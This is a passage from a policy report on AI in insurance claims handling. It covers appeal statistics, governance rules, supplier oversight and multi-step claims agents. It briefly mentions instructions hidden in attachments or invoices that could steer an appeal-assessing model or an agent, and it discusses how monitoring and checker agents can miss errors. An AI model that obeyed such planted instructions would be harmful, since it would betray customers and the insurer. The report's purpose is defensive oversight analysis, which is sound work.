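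It is tempting to read the first set of figures as showing that four refusals in five were wrong. They don't show that. Out of 3.2 million refusals, patients appealed about 374,000 and won about 306,000. The successful appeals therefore make up 0.117 × 0.817, or about 9.6%, of all refusals. The error rate among the other 88.3% is unknown. Treating an overturned refusal as a mistake for the moment, the overall error rate is:

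9.6% + 88.3% × (error rate among refusals nobody appealed)

If none of the unappealed refusals were wrong, the share of all refusals that were wrong is 9.6%. If one in ten were wrong, it is 18.4%, and if half were, it is 53.7%. In principle, it could be as high as 97.9%. Narrowing this range would require checking refusals that nobody appealed.

Guessing who tends to appeal does not help much in judging the unappealed refusals either. As with the UnitedHealth refusals, people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would make the unappealed refusals better justified on average. But someone who is very ill, reads little English or trusts the insurer's letter may also give up a strong case. Prior authorisation appeals often come from a doctor's office that knows the system, which may partly explain why they succeed more often than marketplace appeals.

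The overturn rate is close to useless as a measure of accuracy. An insurer may be right to refuse a claim on the evidence it has, then reverse the decision when the doctor sends a missing scan. Careless appeal reviewers can also keep the rate low by upholding wrong refusals. The Cigna doctor who rejected the appeal over the vitamin D test, for example, upheld a refusal that an outside reviewer later reversed. The rate can still help supervisors spot a sudden change after an insurer introduces a new system, or a type of treatment for which nearly all appeals succeed.

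### When the appeal reviewer reads the same summary

For example, an AI summary of a woman's 140-page income protection file leaves out a specialist's letter in her favour. When she appeals, a different handler with full authority to pay reads the same one-page summary and upholds the refusal.

Although the insurer formally did what the guidance asks, with a complaints procedure and human intervention, the second handler could not have found the mistake because both handlers saw the same incomplete evidence. Suppose the tool drops a decisive document from 40 of every 1,000 refused files. Reviewers who open the originals might find 30 of these omissions, while those who read only the summary will find none unless customers point out what is missing.

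This review would not meet Colorado's definition, since the reviewer did not consider the primary evidence. But the act also excludes tools that only summarise or organise information for human review, so a refusal based on a bad summary might never trigger the right to a review, even for a company without the insurers' exemption. A supervisor elsewhere could adopt the definition, which is better than the act's scope, for all appeals.

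The easiest protection to provide is a list, in the refusal letter, of the documents the handler considered, so that the woman can see that the specialist's letter is missing. An insurer might also run a second tool that searches the file only for evidence in the customer's favour, though two tools built on the same model may well miss the same page. The reviewer would still have to read what the tool found. No supervisor appears to have asked for either measure. An examiner can test the review by checking which documents the second reviewer opened in a few upheld appeals.

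### When the customer's AI writes the appeal

A customer might give her refusal letter to a chatbot and have it draft a four-page appeal quoting the policy and several medical guidelines. The insurer's own AI might then compare the appeal with the file and recommend upholding the refusal, with or without a person looking at the result.

A customer who uses AI to write an appeal keeps the same rights. Article 22(3) does not require customers to express their point of view in their own words, and people have long asked lawyers or relatives to write for them. If the insurer's software rejects the appeal by itself, that is probably a second automated decision with the same duties attached. Help from AI also benefits customers, because the trouble of writing an appeal is presumably much of the reason people don't make one.

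The difficulty for insurers is the number of appeals. If patients had appealed half of the Medicare Advantage refusals of 2023 instead of 11.7%, insurers would have faced about 1.6 million appeals, more than four times as many. Some would cite guidelines that do not exist. Insurers would be under strong pressure to let software answer the appeals, and a rule like Colorado's, which lets a company weigh the cost of review, might give them an argument for doing so. That argument should carry little weight when the insurer's own refusals cause the appeals, because a company that saves money by refusing claims quickly can expect to spend some of it on having people read the objections.

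Fluent writing also becomes a poor guide to the strength of a case. Handlers will need to look at the evidence behind a well-argued letter, and a model that assesses appeals may respond to confident prose or even to instructions hidden in an attachment. EIOPA expects AI systems to withstand attempts to manipulate their outputs, which would cover hidden instructions. A workable arrangement would be for software to check citations, find the documents and grant clear appeals, and for a person to decide every appeal the software would reject. That person should start from the disputed fact and the original document, because polished summaries from each side can leave out both.

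Easier appeals will also change the statistics. If many more people with weak cases appeal, the overturn rate will fall even if the quality of the insurer's first decisions stays the same. A supervisor comparing 2023 with later years could easily mistake this for better decisions.

### What the insurer owes customers who never appealed

Suppose an update makes a household claims model misapply the exclusion for gradual damage, and the insurer wrongly refuses 900 claims over eleven weeks. Thirty customers appeal, and a reviewer notices the pattern. The insurer pays those 30, but the other 870 don't know that their claims were wrongly refused.

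The guidance on AI says little about customers who do not complain. EIOPA wants redress mechanisms that let harmed customers seek a remedy, and the IAIS wants them to be able to challenge the system's output. Both rely on the customer to act first. In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority's general guidance on complaints goes further, telling a firm that finds a recurring problem to consider whether it should act for customers who may have lost out but have not complained. That guidance predates current AI systems but applies to them unchanged.

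The case for contacting all 870 is that their policies covered the damage, so the insurer owed them payment on the day it refused, regardless of any special rule about AI. They were still owed the money even though they had not complained, although time limits for legal claims may eventually run out. The expense of reopening closed files, which other policyholders would pay for through their premiums, is a weak objection when the fault was in software, since the insurer can usually identify the files that passed through the faulty version and run them again. The objection has some force when a careless handler has made scattered mistakes over several years, because finding them means rereading every file.

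A sensible remedy would be proportionate to the harm. If the model underpaid claims by €60, the insurer can send the difference with interest and an explanation. If it refused claims outright, a person should reread each file that the corrected system would treat differently, along with any where the result remains doubtful. Refused medical treatment is harder to put right, because by the time approval comes the patient may have paid for the operation, gone without it or died. In those cases the insurer ought to contact the patient or family quickly and offer to reimburse what they spent. It should also tell the supervisor before any of the 30 people who appealed do.

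## Who answers for the system: boards, managers, control functions and suppliers

A handler who checks a refusal can catch a mistake in that file, but she cannot easily see that a system is getting worse. Suppose a tool estimates car repairs from photographs, and the prices it learned from are 18 months old. If repair prices have risen by 8% a year, the tool will estimate €1,850 for a repair that now costs about €2,076. The handler approves the estimate because prices vary between garages by more than that difference. To find the error, someone has to compare thousands of estimates with the garages' invoices. That person also needs the power to have the tool corrected or switched off.

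This work is oversight of the whole system rather than review of individual cases. It includes deciding whether to use the tool and for which claims. The IAIS and EIOPA have written more about this oversight than about the individual reviewer, mostly as advice on applying governance rules that insurers already follow.

### Responsibility from design to retirement

The IAIS holds that AI does not change what supervisors expect of a board. Directors must still separate the people who run a process from the people who check it, and must still challenge senior managers. But AI makes it easier to lose track of who is responsible, so the IAIS suggests a matrix that shows who answers for the system at each stage: design, approval, development, procurement, deployment, monitoring and decommissioning. It also suggests a structured handover between stages. In its example, a data scientist is responsible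 for the first release, but responsibility may pass to the business area as the system adapts to new information about policyholders. Without a recorded handover, the data scientist and the claims manager may each assume that the other is watching the results.

Where AI supports important decisions, the IAIS wants directors or senior managers to understand its risks and limits well enough to challenge its output. For an insurer that uses AI heavily in processes that significantly affect customers, it calls sufficient expertise on the board "essential". A director would not need to know how to build a neural network, but would need to recognise that 94% accuracy is weak evidence that a model works well when 90% of claims deserve payment anyway, because a program that approved every claim would be 90% accurate.

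The IAIS also says that the people who oversee a system should be independent of its development, and it describes them as a "second line". In this common way of organising controls, staff who run the business are the first line, risk and compliance staff who check them are the second, and internal auditors are the third. Claims handlers belong to the first line, so an insurer that points to its handlers when a supervisor asks about human oversight has explained who oversees individual cases but not who oversees the system. Senior managers may also set performance indicators for each AI system and report them regularly to the board.

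### The role of each function

EIOPA bases its advice on Solvency II, which requires effective internal controls at all levels of an insurer. In its opinion, EIOPA says insurers should define roles, responsibilities and escalation procedures in policy documents, covering a system's whole life. Board members are responsible for the overall use of AI and need to know how the insurer uses it and what could go wrong. The compliance and audit functions check that this use is lawful, and the data protection officer checks that personal data is handled lawfully. The actuarial function controls the systems within its remit, such as those that help calculate reserves, the money set aside for future claims.

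Insurers may add an AI officer or a committee, or outsource some oversight functions, but they remain responsible. Staff need training suited to their roles. EIOPA also expects overseers to help find and reduce bias, and expects guardrails that keep the system working as intended.

The list does not include the risk management function or the claims manager, who would probably be the first to hear of a run of wrong refusals. EIOPA does not present it as complete, but an insurer could copy it into a policy and still have nobody responsible for noticing that the company has begun to refuse too many leak claims. An escalation procedure would have to cover that case, so that a handler who sees the third mistake of the same kind knows whom to tell and that person has the authority to act. Actuaries also have more reason to watch claims models than EIOPA's examples suggest, because a model that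 speeds up or reduces payments distorts the payment history they use to estimate reserves.

The opinion excludes systems that the AI Act prohibits or classes as high-risk, so it covers most claims systems. From August 2027, two years after publication, EIOPA plans to look at how national supervisors have applied it.

### Rules in the United States, Britain and Canada

The NAIC's model bulletin of December 2023 calls for insurers to have a written programme for the responsible use of AI. The Wisconsin Office of the Commissioner of Insurance's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Insurance* (2025) is one state's version. Senior managers accountable to the board or a board committee should run the programme. It should cover each system from design to retirement, including systems bought from suppliers. It should also set out chains of command, the independence of decision-makers at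 each stage, and the limits on automation. Insurers can build the programme into their existing risk management.

The binding duties come from existing statutes, so an insurer probably does not break the law merely by lacking a programme. But without one it would find it harder to show that its claims system complies with the law, and the state can question it about its AI either way.

By 1 May 2026, 24 states and the District of Columbia had adopted the bulletin, according to the NAIC (2026). California, Colorado, New York and Texas had insurance rules or guidance of their own. The other 22 states, including Florida and Arizona, had neither, though Arizona has a separate law on medical refusals.

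Colorado's insurance regulation is binding, and InsureReinsure's *NAIC Model Bulletin on the Use of AI Systems by Insurers* (2024) called it more prescriptive than the NAIC bulletin. It applied only to life insurers until 15 October 2025, when amendments extending it to private motor and health insurers took effect. They must have a documented governance framework that the board oversees and senior managers are responsible for, and must report to the state on their compliance. Because the regulation implements the state's insurance law on algorithms and outside consumer data, it may not cover a claims model that uses only the claim file.

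Britain also holds insurers' senior managers personally responsible. Under the binding Senior Managers and Certification Regime, each has a written statement of responsibilities. If the insurer breaks a rule in a manager's area, the supervisor can penalise that manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. The regime has no separate post for AI, so a claims model will usually be the responsibility of the managers of claims, operations or risk, and an insurer could easily fail to assign it to any of them. It is fairer to penalise a senior manager than a physician who signs refusals, because the manager can change the model, the number of staff and the deadlines.

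The Financial Conduct Authority's Consumer Duty is also binding. It requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers and to avoid causing them foreseeable harm. Firms must monitor customers' outcomes, and the board must review a report on them at least once a year. The Duty applies in the same way whether software or a handler refuses a claim. An insurer that cannot tell whether its model refuses valid claims would have difficulty writing the report on outcomes.

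Canada's federal solvency supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), has issued Guideline E-23 on model risk. This supervisory guidance takes effect on 1 May 2027 and covers AI as well as older statistical models. Under it, insurers should keep an inventory of their models, rate the risk of each one and govern it throughout its life. Because OSFI's concern is solvency, the guideline is mainly useful against errors that cost the insurer money. A model that underpays every claim by 5% makes the insurer look healthier, at least for a while. The provinces would have to deal with that error, since they supervise how insurers treat customers.

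### What "ongoing" oversight adds

An approval covers a system as it was when approved. The out-of-date repair tool is an example of model drift, which Wisconsin defines as a decline in performance when the data in use diverges from the training data. The IAIS suggests automated alerts for significant changes in the data, and regular retraining and validation. EIOPA wants performance measures that reveal drift early enough to correct it.

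The IAIS also suggests that insurers define expected outcomes before they see the results. A manager who sees the refusal rate rise from 6% to 8% can usually think of an innocent explanation, such as a wet winter. If she wrote down beforehand that any rate above 7% needs an investigation, she will find it harder to dismiss the rise.

The IAIS warns that a system that recalibrates itself moves away from the "latest signed-off model version". The same happens when a supplier replaces the underlying model, or when a member of staff edits the prompt, the written instructions that a generative AI tool follows. If the instruction "list the evidence relevant to this claim" becomes "list the reasons to doubt this claim", the summaries will change even though the model is the same. Neither the IAIS nor EIOPA expressly asks for fresh approval after such a change, but the need for it follows from what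 they do ask for, because nobody has approved the changed system.

Re-approval need not be slow. An insurer can run the new version on claims that experienced staff have already decided, and have a person review every claim where the result differs. In the earlier example, where an update misapplied the exclusion for gradual damage, this test would probably have shown, before any customer received a letter, that a cluster of leak claims had changed from payment to refusal.

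Someone must also be able to stop the system. The IAIS asks insurers to examine the need for "so-called kill switches", which shut a system down under conditions set in advance. For a claims model, the condition might be that the share of claims refused in a day reaches twice its usual level, or that the model starts receiving documents in a language it was never tested on. Setting the condition in advance helps because the manager who would otherwise decide may have promised savings from the system, and so have a reason to keep it running.

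The power to suspend a system is of little use if the insurer cannot manage without it. Working manually at 15 minutes a claim, the five reviewers at the insurer described earlier could decide only 120 of its 2,000 daily claims, so the backlog would reach 9,400 after a working week. A manager who knows this will hesitate to suspend the system, and may be right to if the fault is small. The IAIS advises insurers to test plans for the failure of an AI supplier, including a return to manual work, and the same plans would also let them stop a faulty system. It would also help if managers could stop a model's refusals while letting it go on paying simple claims.

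### Systems bought from a supplier

An insurer remains responsible for a system that it buys. The customer contracts with the insurer and has no say in which supplier it uses. The supervisor licenses the insurer and usually has no direct power over the software company. If buying a model transferred responsibility, insurers could avoid the claims rules by outsourcing every difficult decision. Under Standard 8.8 of the IAIS's core principles, insurers should oversee outsourced material activities at least as closely as internal ones. In the United States, the NAIC's bulletin places no direct requirements on suppliers, as the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out.

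The insurer has to get by contract what it needs in order to oversee the system. The IAIS suggests terms on:

- transparency about the model's architecture and the sources of its training data
- regular independent audits
- commitments to ethical principles in line with the insurer's own
- continuing performance monitoring, under a service-level agreement
- defined processes for updating and retraining the model

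Wisconsin also looks for contract terms that require the supplier to cooperate with a supervisor's inquiries, but asks for such terms only "where appropriate and available". EIOPA accepts that a supplier may withhold details to protect its intellectual property. The insurer should then compensate, for instance through external audits or its own testing. A claims department would probably benefit most from terms that give it notice before each version change and let it stay on the old version for a period. Both are more specific than anything the IAIS or EIOPA lists, but without them the insurer cannot test an update before it affects customers.

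Many insurers lack the bargaining power to obtain such terms. Sullivan & Cromwell reports that concern about smaller insurers being unable to make suppliers comply led the NAIC to set up a task force on supervising third-party data and models. In a comment published in the IAIS's *Resolution of public consultation comments on draft Application Paper*, the Insurance Council of Australia said that suppliers might take their business elsewhere unless the whole industry made the same demands.

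The Global Federation of Insurance Associations (GFIA) proposed that an insurer's duty to evaluate AI from suppliers should depend on the product. An insurer can do little to validate a general-purpose model from a large technology company beyond comparing it with others. If it buys an underwriting tool built on such a model, it can measure the tool's accuracy on a representative sample of past cases without access to the underlying model. When AI is a small part of a larger software package, such as a search function for contracts, GFIA doubted that an evaluation would be worthwhile.

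The IAIS made no change, and replied that "proportionate oversight" might conflict with Standard 8.8 or might already be part of it. GFIA's distinction is still the more useful guide for a claims department because it shows what an insurer can do without the supplier's help, but it does not reduce the insurer's responsibility. An insurer that can neither inspect a claims model nor test it on its own past claims has no sound basis for letting the model refuse claims.

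### When nobody can fully explain the system

Nobody can say exactly why a large neural network read a photograph or a medical report as it did. The IAIS says that stronger human oversight or data management can make up for this, in view of the benefits of such systems. Where the risks are high, or the tools for explaining a model have limits, it says an insurer could consider a simpler one. EIOPA also accepts that such measures can make up for limited explainability in systems that process images, video or text, provided that no suitable alternative exists. The best defence of accepting systems on these terms also rests on testing on past cases.

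One objection to using human review to compensate for an opaque system is that oversight is hardest there. A reviewer who does not know why the system recommended refusing a claim cannot find flaws in its reasoning. She can only agree or disagree, and research on automation bias suggests that she will agree too often. On this view, the system needs better explanations, and adding a reviewer only makes it look safer. Explanation tools do not fully answer the objection. The European Financial Congress, a Polish forum, told the IAIS that the two best-known tools, LIME and SHAP, are inadequate for complex models such as generative AI. A language model can write fluent reasons for its own recommendation, but those reasons are another output and may not describe how it reached the recommendation.

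A reviewer can check an answer without knowing how the system produced it. She can compare a repair estimate with the photographs and a price list, or a refused flight claim with the airline's records. Claims managers already review their colleagues' files this way. Checks across many cases can also reveal problems that no single explanation would, such as a model refusing valid claims from one district twice as often as from others, even if each refusal letter sounds reasonable. The IAIS says that AI may require more emphasis on monitoring outcomes than on controls before release.

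Outcome checks can miss rare errors. If 2% of refusals are wrong, a careful check of 200 random refusals has a 98% chance of finding at least one mistake. If 0.2% are wrong, the chance is only 33%. An explanation showing that the system relied on an irrelevant fact might expose such a rare fault sooner.

The reply also works only if the reviewer has something to compare the answer with. A fraud score is a guess about a hidden intention, and an estimate of how many days of nursing care a patient will need is a forecast. On the day of the decision, no document in the file can show that either is wrong. For systems like these, the objection seems right, and a handler's approval should not count as a substitute for the missing explanation. The insurer can still use a fraud score to choose which files to investigate, as long as any refusal rests on evidence that a person could check. Most claims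 questions are easier to check, because the policy and the documents exist independently of the system.

### The industry's case for proportionality

Insurers made most of their objections when the IAIS consulted on its draft paper between November 2024 and February 2025. They did not oppose oversight as such. The federation GFIA's *AI supervision of the insurance industry must be ‘balanced and proportionate’* (2025) argued that insurers already work under established rules, that supervisors should build on those instead of duplicating them, and that overly prescriptive guidance would soon be obsolete. GFIA also told the IAIS that the section on human oversight was too detailed, because a company's size and the type of system affect how it should organise responsibility.

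The Institute of International Finance, which represents banks and other financial firms worldwide, went further. It counted 16 uses of "should" in three paragraphs on boards and managers. It argued that most directors are not technologists, so trained managers should scrutinize AI systems and boards should focus on the most important matters. It also said kill switches might be impracticable or unnecessary for some systems.

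This argument is strong for an invoice reader but weak for a model that refuses claims. A board that discussed every AI tool would soon stop paying attention to any of them. But how readily to refuse claims is a central decision for an insurer, and directors who may leave the software to managers still need to ask about its results.

The IAIS made several concessions. It added a new section on proportionality and a summary of AI's benefits. The final version often refers to "Board and/or Senior Management" where the draft referred only to boards. Insurers now need to examine kill switches only "where applicable". The draft also said insurers should ensure that systems operate only under the conditions they were designed for. Japanese insurers and GFIA objected that nobody can foresee every situation, and the final paper asks insurers to work on reliability and to design systems that fail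 safely or pass doubtful cases to a person.

The IAIS accepted a proposal from an industry body, the General Insurance Association of Japan, to add mechanical controls on the inputs and outputs of AI systems. It refused to weaken its wording on suppliers and record keeping. It also rejected a proposal from ForHumanity, a campaign group for AI audits, to require independent audits of AI systems, because it considered the requirement disproportionate.

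The IAIS also softened its advice on testing. After the Institute of International Finance objected to nine uses of "should" in two paragraphs, the IAIS replaced some of them, and the final paper says that insurers "may wish to" regularly assess the performance of their AI systems. This is sensible for a low-risk tool. But if nobody can fully explain a system, relying on human oversight is justified only if the insurer checks outcomes, so a supervisor that accepts the lack of an explanation has good reason to insist on the tests.

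## AI agents that carry out several steps of a claim

Most of the tools described so far do one job and pass the result to a person. A fraud model produces a score, and a summariser condenses a file. An AI agent does several jobs in a row and chooses each one based on the result of the last, so it may have made a dozen small choices before anyone at the insurer looks at the claim.

Mills (2026), in *The Mills Review*, a report on AI in retail finance that Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) commissioned, observes that the label "agentic" now covers older rule-based workflows with little real autonomy. Mills reserves it for systems that decide how to approach a task, which tools to use and when to ask a person. Agents need controls of their own mainly because an insurer can't list every path an agent might take before the agent goes live, as it can for a fixed workflow.

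### A water-damage claim in eight steps

In this hypothetical claim, a pipe joint fails under a woman's bathroom on a Saturday in October. On Monday she writes to her home insurer: "Water came through the kitchen ceiling on Saturday night and brought part of it down. There has been a small stain there since April." The stain came from an overflowing bath, not the pipe. Her policy covers sudden escapes of water but excludes gradual damage, and its excess fell from €600 to €300 when she renewed in June. Repairs will cost €1,400 for the ceiling, €2,300 for the floor and €1,100 for the cabinets. The insurer owes her €4,800 less €300, or €4,500.

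An agent takes the claim through eight steps and makes its mistake at the first.

| Step | What the agent chooses | What later steps no longer see |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the notice | Records a slow leak, with April as the date of loss | The words "Saturday night" |
| 2. Find the policy | Retrieves the version in force in April | The June renewal and its lower excess |
| 3. Check cover | Applies the exclusion for gradual damage and marks cover as doubtful | The clause on sudden escapes of water |
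| 4. Request photos | Asks only for pictures of the ceiling | The floor and the cabinets |
| 5. Estimate the loss | Puts the damage at €1,400 | The other €3,400 |
| 6. Score for fraud | Gives a high score, because a fresh break does not fit a leak dating from April | The origin of the mismatch, at step 1 |
| 7. Draft the decision | Writes a refusal that cites gradual damage | The other possible cause |
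| 8. Pay or refuse | Sends the refusal to the customer, or to a handler for approval | Everything the summary leaves out |

If the insurer requires a handler's approval, she receives one page with a date in April, the exclusion, an estimate of €1,400, a high fraud score and a draft refusal. These entries all derive from the sentence that the agent misread on Monday, so their agreement is no evidence that any of them is right. The handler could find the mistake by reading the customer's 24-word notice, which would take about six seconds, but nothing on the page gives her a reason to open it.

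The fraud score does the most damage. The photographs were the only new evidence that could have exposed the error, because a fresh break does not look like a leak that has run for six months, but the agent treated the mismatch as a sign of dishonesty. A handler who had dealt with the claim from the start would probably have remembered "Saturday night" when she saw the pictures, or telephoned the customer.

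This loss of information is partly a design choice, since a current model could reread such a short file at every step. Insurers may still prefer to pass a few fields between steps because fields are cheaper to process and easier to test. An insurer could limit the risk by having the agent reread the notice before it drafts any refusal, and by putting the customer's own words at the top of the handler's page.

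Some claims are hard to decide even with the complete file. iTnews' *Suncorp to have AI agents in insurance claims process* reports an example from an executive at Suncorp, an Australian insurer. A storm blows a tree onto a retaining wall, the impact damages a pipe, and water from the pipe ruins the carpets in a garage. Cover depends on whether the cause of the loss is the storm, the leak or the falling tree. Experienced handlers could disagree about the cause, so any accuracy figure for the cover check depends partly on whose answer counts as correct.

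### How errors add up

Suppose that each of the eight steps is right 98% of the time and that errors are independent, meaning that a mistake at one step makes a mistake at another neither more nor less likely. The chance that a file contains no error is:

0.98⁸ ≈ 0.851

If an agent carries out eight steps, each with 98% accuracy, and errors are independent, about 15% of files contain at least one error by the end, although a test of any single step would find errors in only 2%. At 99% accuracy per step, the share of files with an error is 7.7%. To keep that share down to 2%, each step would need to be right about 99.75% of the time.

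The 98% figure and the independence of mistakes are both assumptions made for the arithmetic. The share of files containing a mistake could range from 2%, if all the mistakes fell on the same few difficult files, to 16%, if no two fell on the same file. Assuming independence gives a result near the top of this range, so it is more likely to overstate the share of faulty files than to understate it, provided that testers measured each step with correct inputs.

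The calculation understates how bad each faulty file can be. If errors were independent, 139 of the 149 faulty files would contain a single error. But in the water-damage claim, one misreading led to six more errors, and the customer lost the whole €4,500.

An average also doesn't show which claims go wrong. An agent could be right 99.5% of the time about burst washing-machine hoses and 85% of the time about losses with several possible causes. Some errors are harmless, such as a misspelt street name, and a later step may correct others. But a faulty update can put the same error into every file on the same day, and an average of 15% would then be no guide to how many files are wrong.

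Human handlers also make mistakes over eight steps, and few insurers publish how many. An insurer that wants to show its agent is good enough should first measure how many mistakes its own staff make on the same kinds of claim.

General progress in AI does not show that claims agents are reliable enough either. Mills cites research by the group METR, which found that by February 2026 leading models could complete software tasks about 12 hours long unaided. The models succeeded at tasks of that length about half the time. A claims agent has a much shorter task, but it needs to be far more reliable.

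### What insurers say they have deployed

Allianz has published the most detail. Its Project Nemo, which started in Australia in July 2025, handles claims of up to AUD 500 for food that spoils when a storm cuts the power. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes seven agents. A planner starts the work and a cyber agent oversees data security. Others check the cover, compare the claim with the weather records, look for signs of fraud and work out the payment. An audit agent then reviews the process and summarises the other agents' decisions for a member of staff, who decides whether to pay. "By design, payout decisions are never automated," one executive said. The agents' work takes less than five minutes, and the customer's total wait has fallen from four days or more to a day or less.

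Nemo therefore keeps a human in the loop for every claim, but that person starts from an agent's summary. This is probably acceptable for spoiled food claims, because the amount is small and the file contains little that a summary could omit. Allianz says it is exploring agents for simple motor claims and property damage assessments, where a summary could leave out much more.

Allianz's later *For People. For Pets. For Trust* says that potential rejections under the same system go to experienced claims handlers, staff learn how to challenge the system's recommendations, and managers use dashboards to compare its outputs with actual claim outcomes. Unlike the earlier description, it does not mention a person deciding every payment. Allianz may have dropped that step, or it may have described only the part that matters most to customers.

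In German pet insurance, Allianz fully automated 49.7% of claims in 2025. Software extracts details from the vet's invoice, checks them against the policy and passes uncertain cases to staff. This resembles a fixed workflow more than an agent. Pet claims also seldom involve data on a person's health, so the GDPR's strictest conditions on automated decisions will rarely apply.

At Allianz Partners, the group's travel insurance and assistance business, automation seems to have gone further. In the United States, the company began paying certain claims automatically in 2024 and promised that only people would deny them, according to InsurTech Insights' *Allianz Partners Launches New AI-Enhanced Claims Portal*. Its software supplier, Otera, now describes agents that run the process while people deal with exceptions. Otera's *Allianz Partners transforms claims, targeting €300M in profit uplift*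 reports that the average handling time for affected cases fell from 29 days to 3.5, and that the share of claims processed within 12 hours rose from under 10% to over 70%. The agents also decide payments on invoices from a network of 16,500 partners, according to Otera's *Customer Stories & Case Studies*. These are the vendor's figures, and they measure speed, not how often the agents are wrong. Having people handle exceptions protects customers only if every refusal counts as an exception.

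Suncorp planned to start with five agents to take the first report, route it, check cover, send out contractors and calculate the settlement. Its executive said the company wanted a "human gate", at which a person might have to review every claim that an agent would reject. iTnews reports that Suncorp also has a library of about 100 controls for different AI risks and a platform that records each agent's actions in real time. The executive claimed 99% accuracy for agents that work out the cause of a loss and whether the policy covers it, but iTnews does not explain how Suncorp measured this.

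Smaller insurers are adopting agents too. Al Wathba Insurance in the United Arab Emirates uses them to read, classify and route customers' cases and to suggest the next action, while its staff make every consequential decision, according to Khaleej Times' *Al Wathba Insurance goes live with agentic AI* (2026). The article reads like a company announcement. Agents also check the quality of every case, whereas the company used to check a sample of 20% to 30%. Even when an agent checks every case, it can miss the same problem in all of them.

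Most of these insurers draw the line between paying a claim and refusing it. None of the accounts includes an independent evaluation or a count of wrong decisions.

### Controls on what an agent may do

The simplest control is to withhold permissions. If an agent has no access to customers' bank details, no instruction hidden in a plumber's invoice can make it change them. An insurer can also cap each payment and the daily total. Ordinary software can enforce these limits, so they hold even when the model goes wrong, but they do not stop errors below them. If the agent overpays 300 claims by €90 each, the insurer loses €27,000 even if every payment is far below a €1,000 cap. Payment caps also do not prevent wrongful refusals. For refusals, the equivalent limit is to give the agent no means of sending a refusal letter.

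Another control is to require a person's approval before any step that is hard to reverse. Mills expects retail financial firms to automate more where tasks are routine and easy to undo, and to control actions more tightly where they are valuable or material to a customer's outcome. Steps that are hard to reverse can be difficult to identify. Most refusals are final in practice because few customers appeal, even though the insurer can always withdraw the letter. *AI Oversight Isn't a Yes-or-No Question*, by the consultancy Datos Insights, rightly treats a refusal of cover as hard to undo. Some less obvious steps are even harder to reverse. A builder who tears out a kitchen ceiling destroys the evidence of what caused the damage, and a warning in a fraud database that other insurers consult could affect the customer for years.

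An approver can catch problems visible at that moment but will miss whatever an earlier step has hidden. Approving every step can also take more time than reviewers have. At the insurer with 2,000 claims a day, approving all eight steps would mean 16,000 approvals. At one minute each, they would take about 267 hours, and the five reviewers have 30 hours between them. *Automated Decisions, Human Consequences* (2026), by the British law firm TLT, warns insurers that a system's output can quickly outgrow their capacity to review it and advises them to map that bottleneck before they expand.

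An insurer therefore has to choose a few points for approval, and the end of the chain isn't always the best one. On the assumptions above, a person who corrected every mistake in the first three steps would only reduce the share of faulty files from 14.9% to 9.6%. But she would remove the mistakes that make all the later steps wrong, including the one in the water-damage claim. Checking the cause, date and policy version takes a minute or two and requires little more than the notice and the policy record.

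An escalation trigger passes a file to a person when it meets some condition, such as an estimate above €3,000 or a customer asking for a human. Triggers catch the problems that the insurer anticipated. Many, like the one in Allianz's pet insurance system, also depend on the software detecting its own uncertainty, so they miss mistakes it makes confidently. The water-damage claim would not have set off such a trigger at the first step, because the agent found a cause and a date and went on. The insurer should add triggers that don't depend on the model's confidence, such as one for any conflict between the photographs and the recorded date of loss. That trigger would have stopped the claim at step six, and a person would have looked into the reason for the conflict before it was added to a fraud score.

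Step logs store what the agent received, did and produced at each stage. After a complaint, the insurer can use them to find the step that failed and search for other customers' files that failed in the same way. Mitton and Smith describe logging prompts and outputs as a key part of European insurers' governance of generative AI. Allianz is developing agents for motor and health claims with the AI company Anthropic, and in January 2026 it promised a record of every decision with its rationale and data source. The recorded rationale needs the same caution as any reasons a model writes for its own output. A log can prevent errors only if somebody reads it, and it does not show questions the agent never asked.

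The last control is to stop the agent and undo what it has done. Any claims system must have a shut-off and someone willing to use it, but stopping an agent also leaves work half-finished. Some customers will have sent photographs that nobody has seen, and others will be waiting for a builder the agent was about to book. Staff need a list of these claims and the next action for each. Undoing the agent's work means recovering payments, cancelling contractors, withdrawing letters and deleting fraud warnings. This can start only after someone notices the fault. If that takes three days and the agent handles 2,000 claims a day, staff will have 6,000 files to recheck, and some customers will have borrowed money to pay for repairs.

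Some insurers, including Allianz and Al Wathba, use an agent to check the other agents. This helps catch arithmetic errors, missing fields and payments that don't match the policy. But if the checker reads only what the other agents wrote, it will approve the refusal in the water-damage claim, because the steps from the second to the last are consistent. The checker needs to read the original documents and preferably run on a different model from the agents it checks.

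### What supervisors have said about agents

No insurance supervisor appears to have issued binding rules specific to AI claims agents. The general duties on claims handling, data protection and outsourcing apply to them as to any other system. So far, supervisors have addressed these agents only in plans, surveys and remarks.

The IAIS is preparing a report on agentic AI, due early in 2027, for its members only, according to its *Digital innovation* web page. The report is meant to help supervisors identify risks to insurers' solvency and to their customers, according to Lehtmets (2026) in *InsurTech4Good.com Weekly Newsletter*. Insurers will not be able to read it, but supervisors may draw on it when questioning them. In 2026 the IAIS also gave members its question bank on AI governance and risk management and held webinars on how to use it.

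EIOPA's survey of insurers describes the market but sets no requirements. Of the 84 agentic use cases that insurers reported, 49 dealt with customers and 35 with back-office work, according to DLA Piper, and the few in production included chatbots that give information on claims. Lehtmets notes that the data dates from summer 2025, about when Nemo began, so the survey probably understates what insurers now run. When the results came out, EIOPA's chair, Petra Hielkema, said she wanted adoption to continue gradually and with strong human oversight. Her statement expresses a preference and carries less weight than an EIOPA opinion or guideline.

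Two British publications cover agents in more detail, though neither is a rule. The first is Sheldon Mills's report, which the FCA published in July 2026. Mills describes five roles for people working with AI. An operator uses AI as a tool, and a collaborator plans and acts with it. A consultant gives guidance and decides after the software has compared the options. An approver authorises actions the software has prepared, and an observer watches software that acts continuously within agreed limits. In the terms used earlier, an approver is in the loop and an observer is on the loop. Mills says firms must decide where approval is necessary, what reviewers should see and how to record their challenges. He warns that oversight weakens when reviewers have too much to do, lack information or trust the output too readily. He also thinks full autonomy is unlikely to suit Britain's rules or its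 public.

Seers (2026) notes in *Financial Services' AI Dangers Highlighted by Regulator's Review* that the FCA does not have to act on the report. In its response, the FCA said that relying on the Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers Regime had been critical to keeping pace with the technology. In *Report issued by the Mills Review*, A&O Shearman expects both regimes to stay as they are, with some clarification of how they apply to autonomous AI, and a publication on good and poor practice to follow later in 2026. That publication could be the first British text to describe for claims managers what makes an AI agent acceptable.

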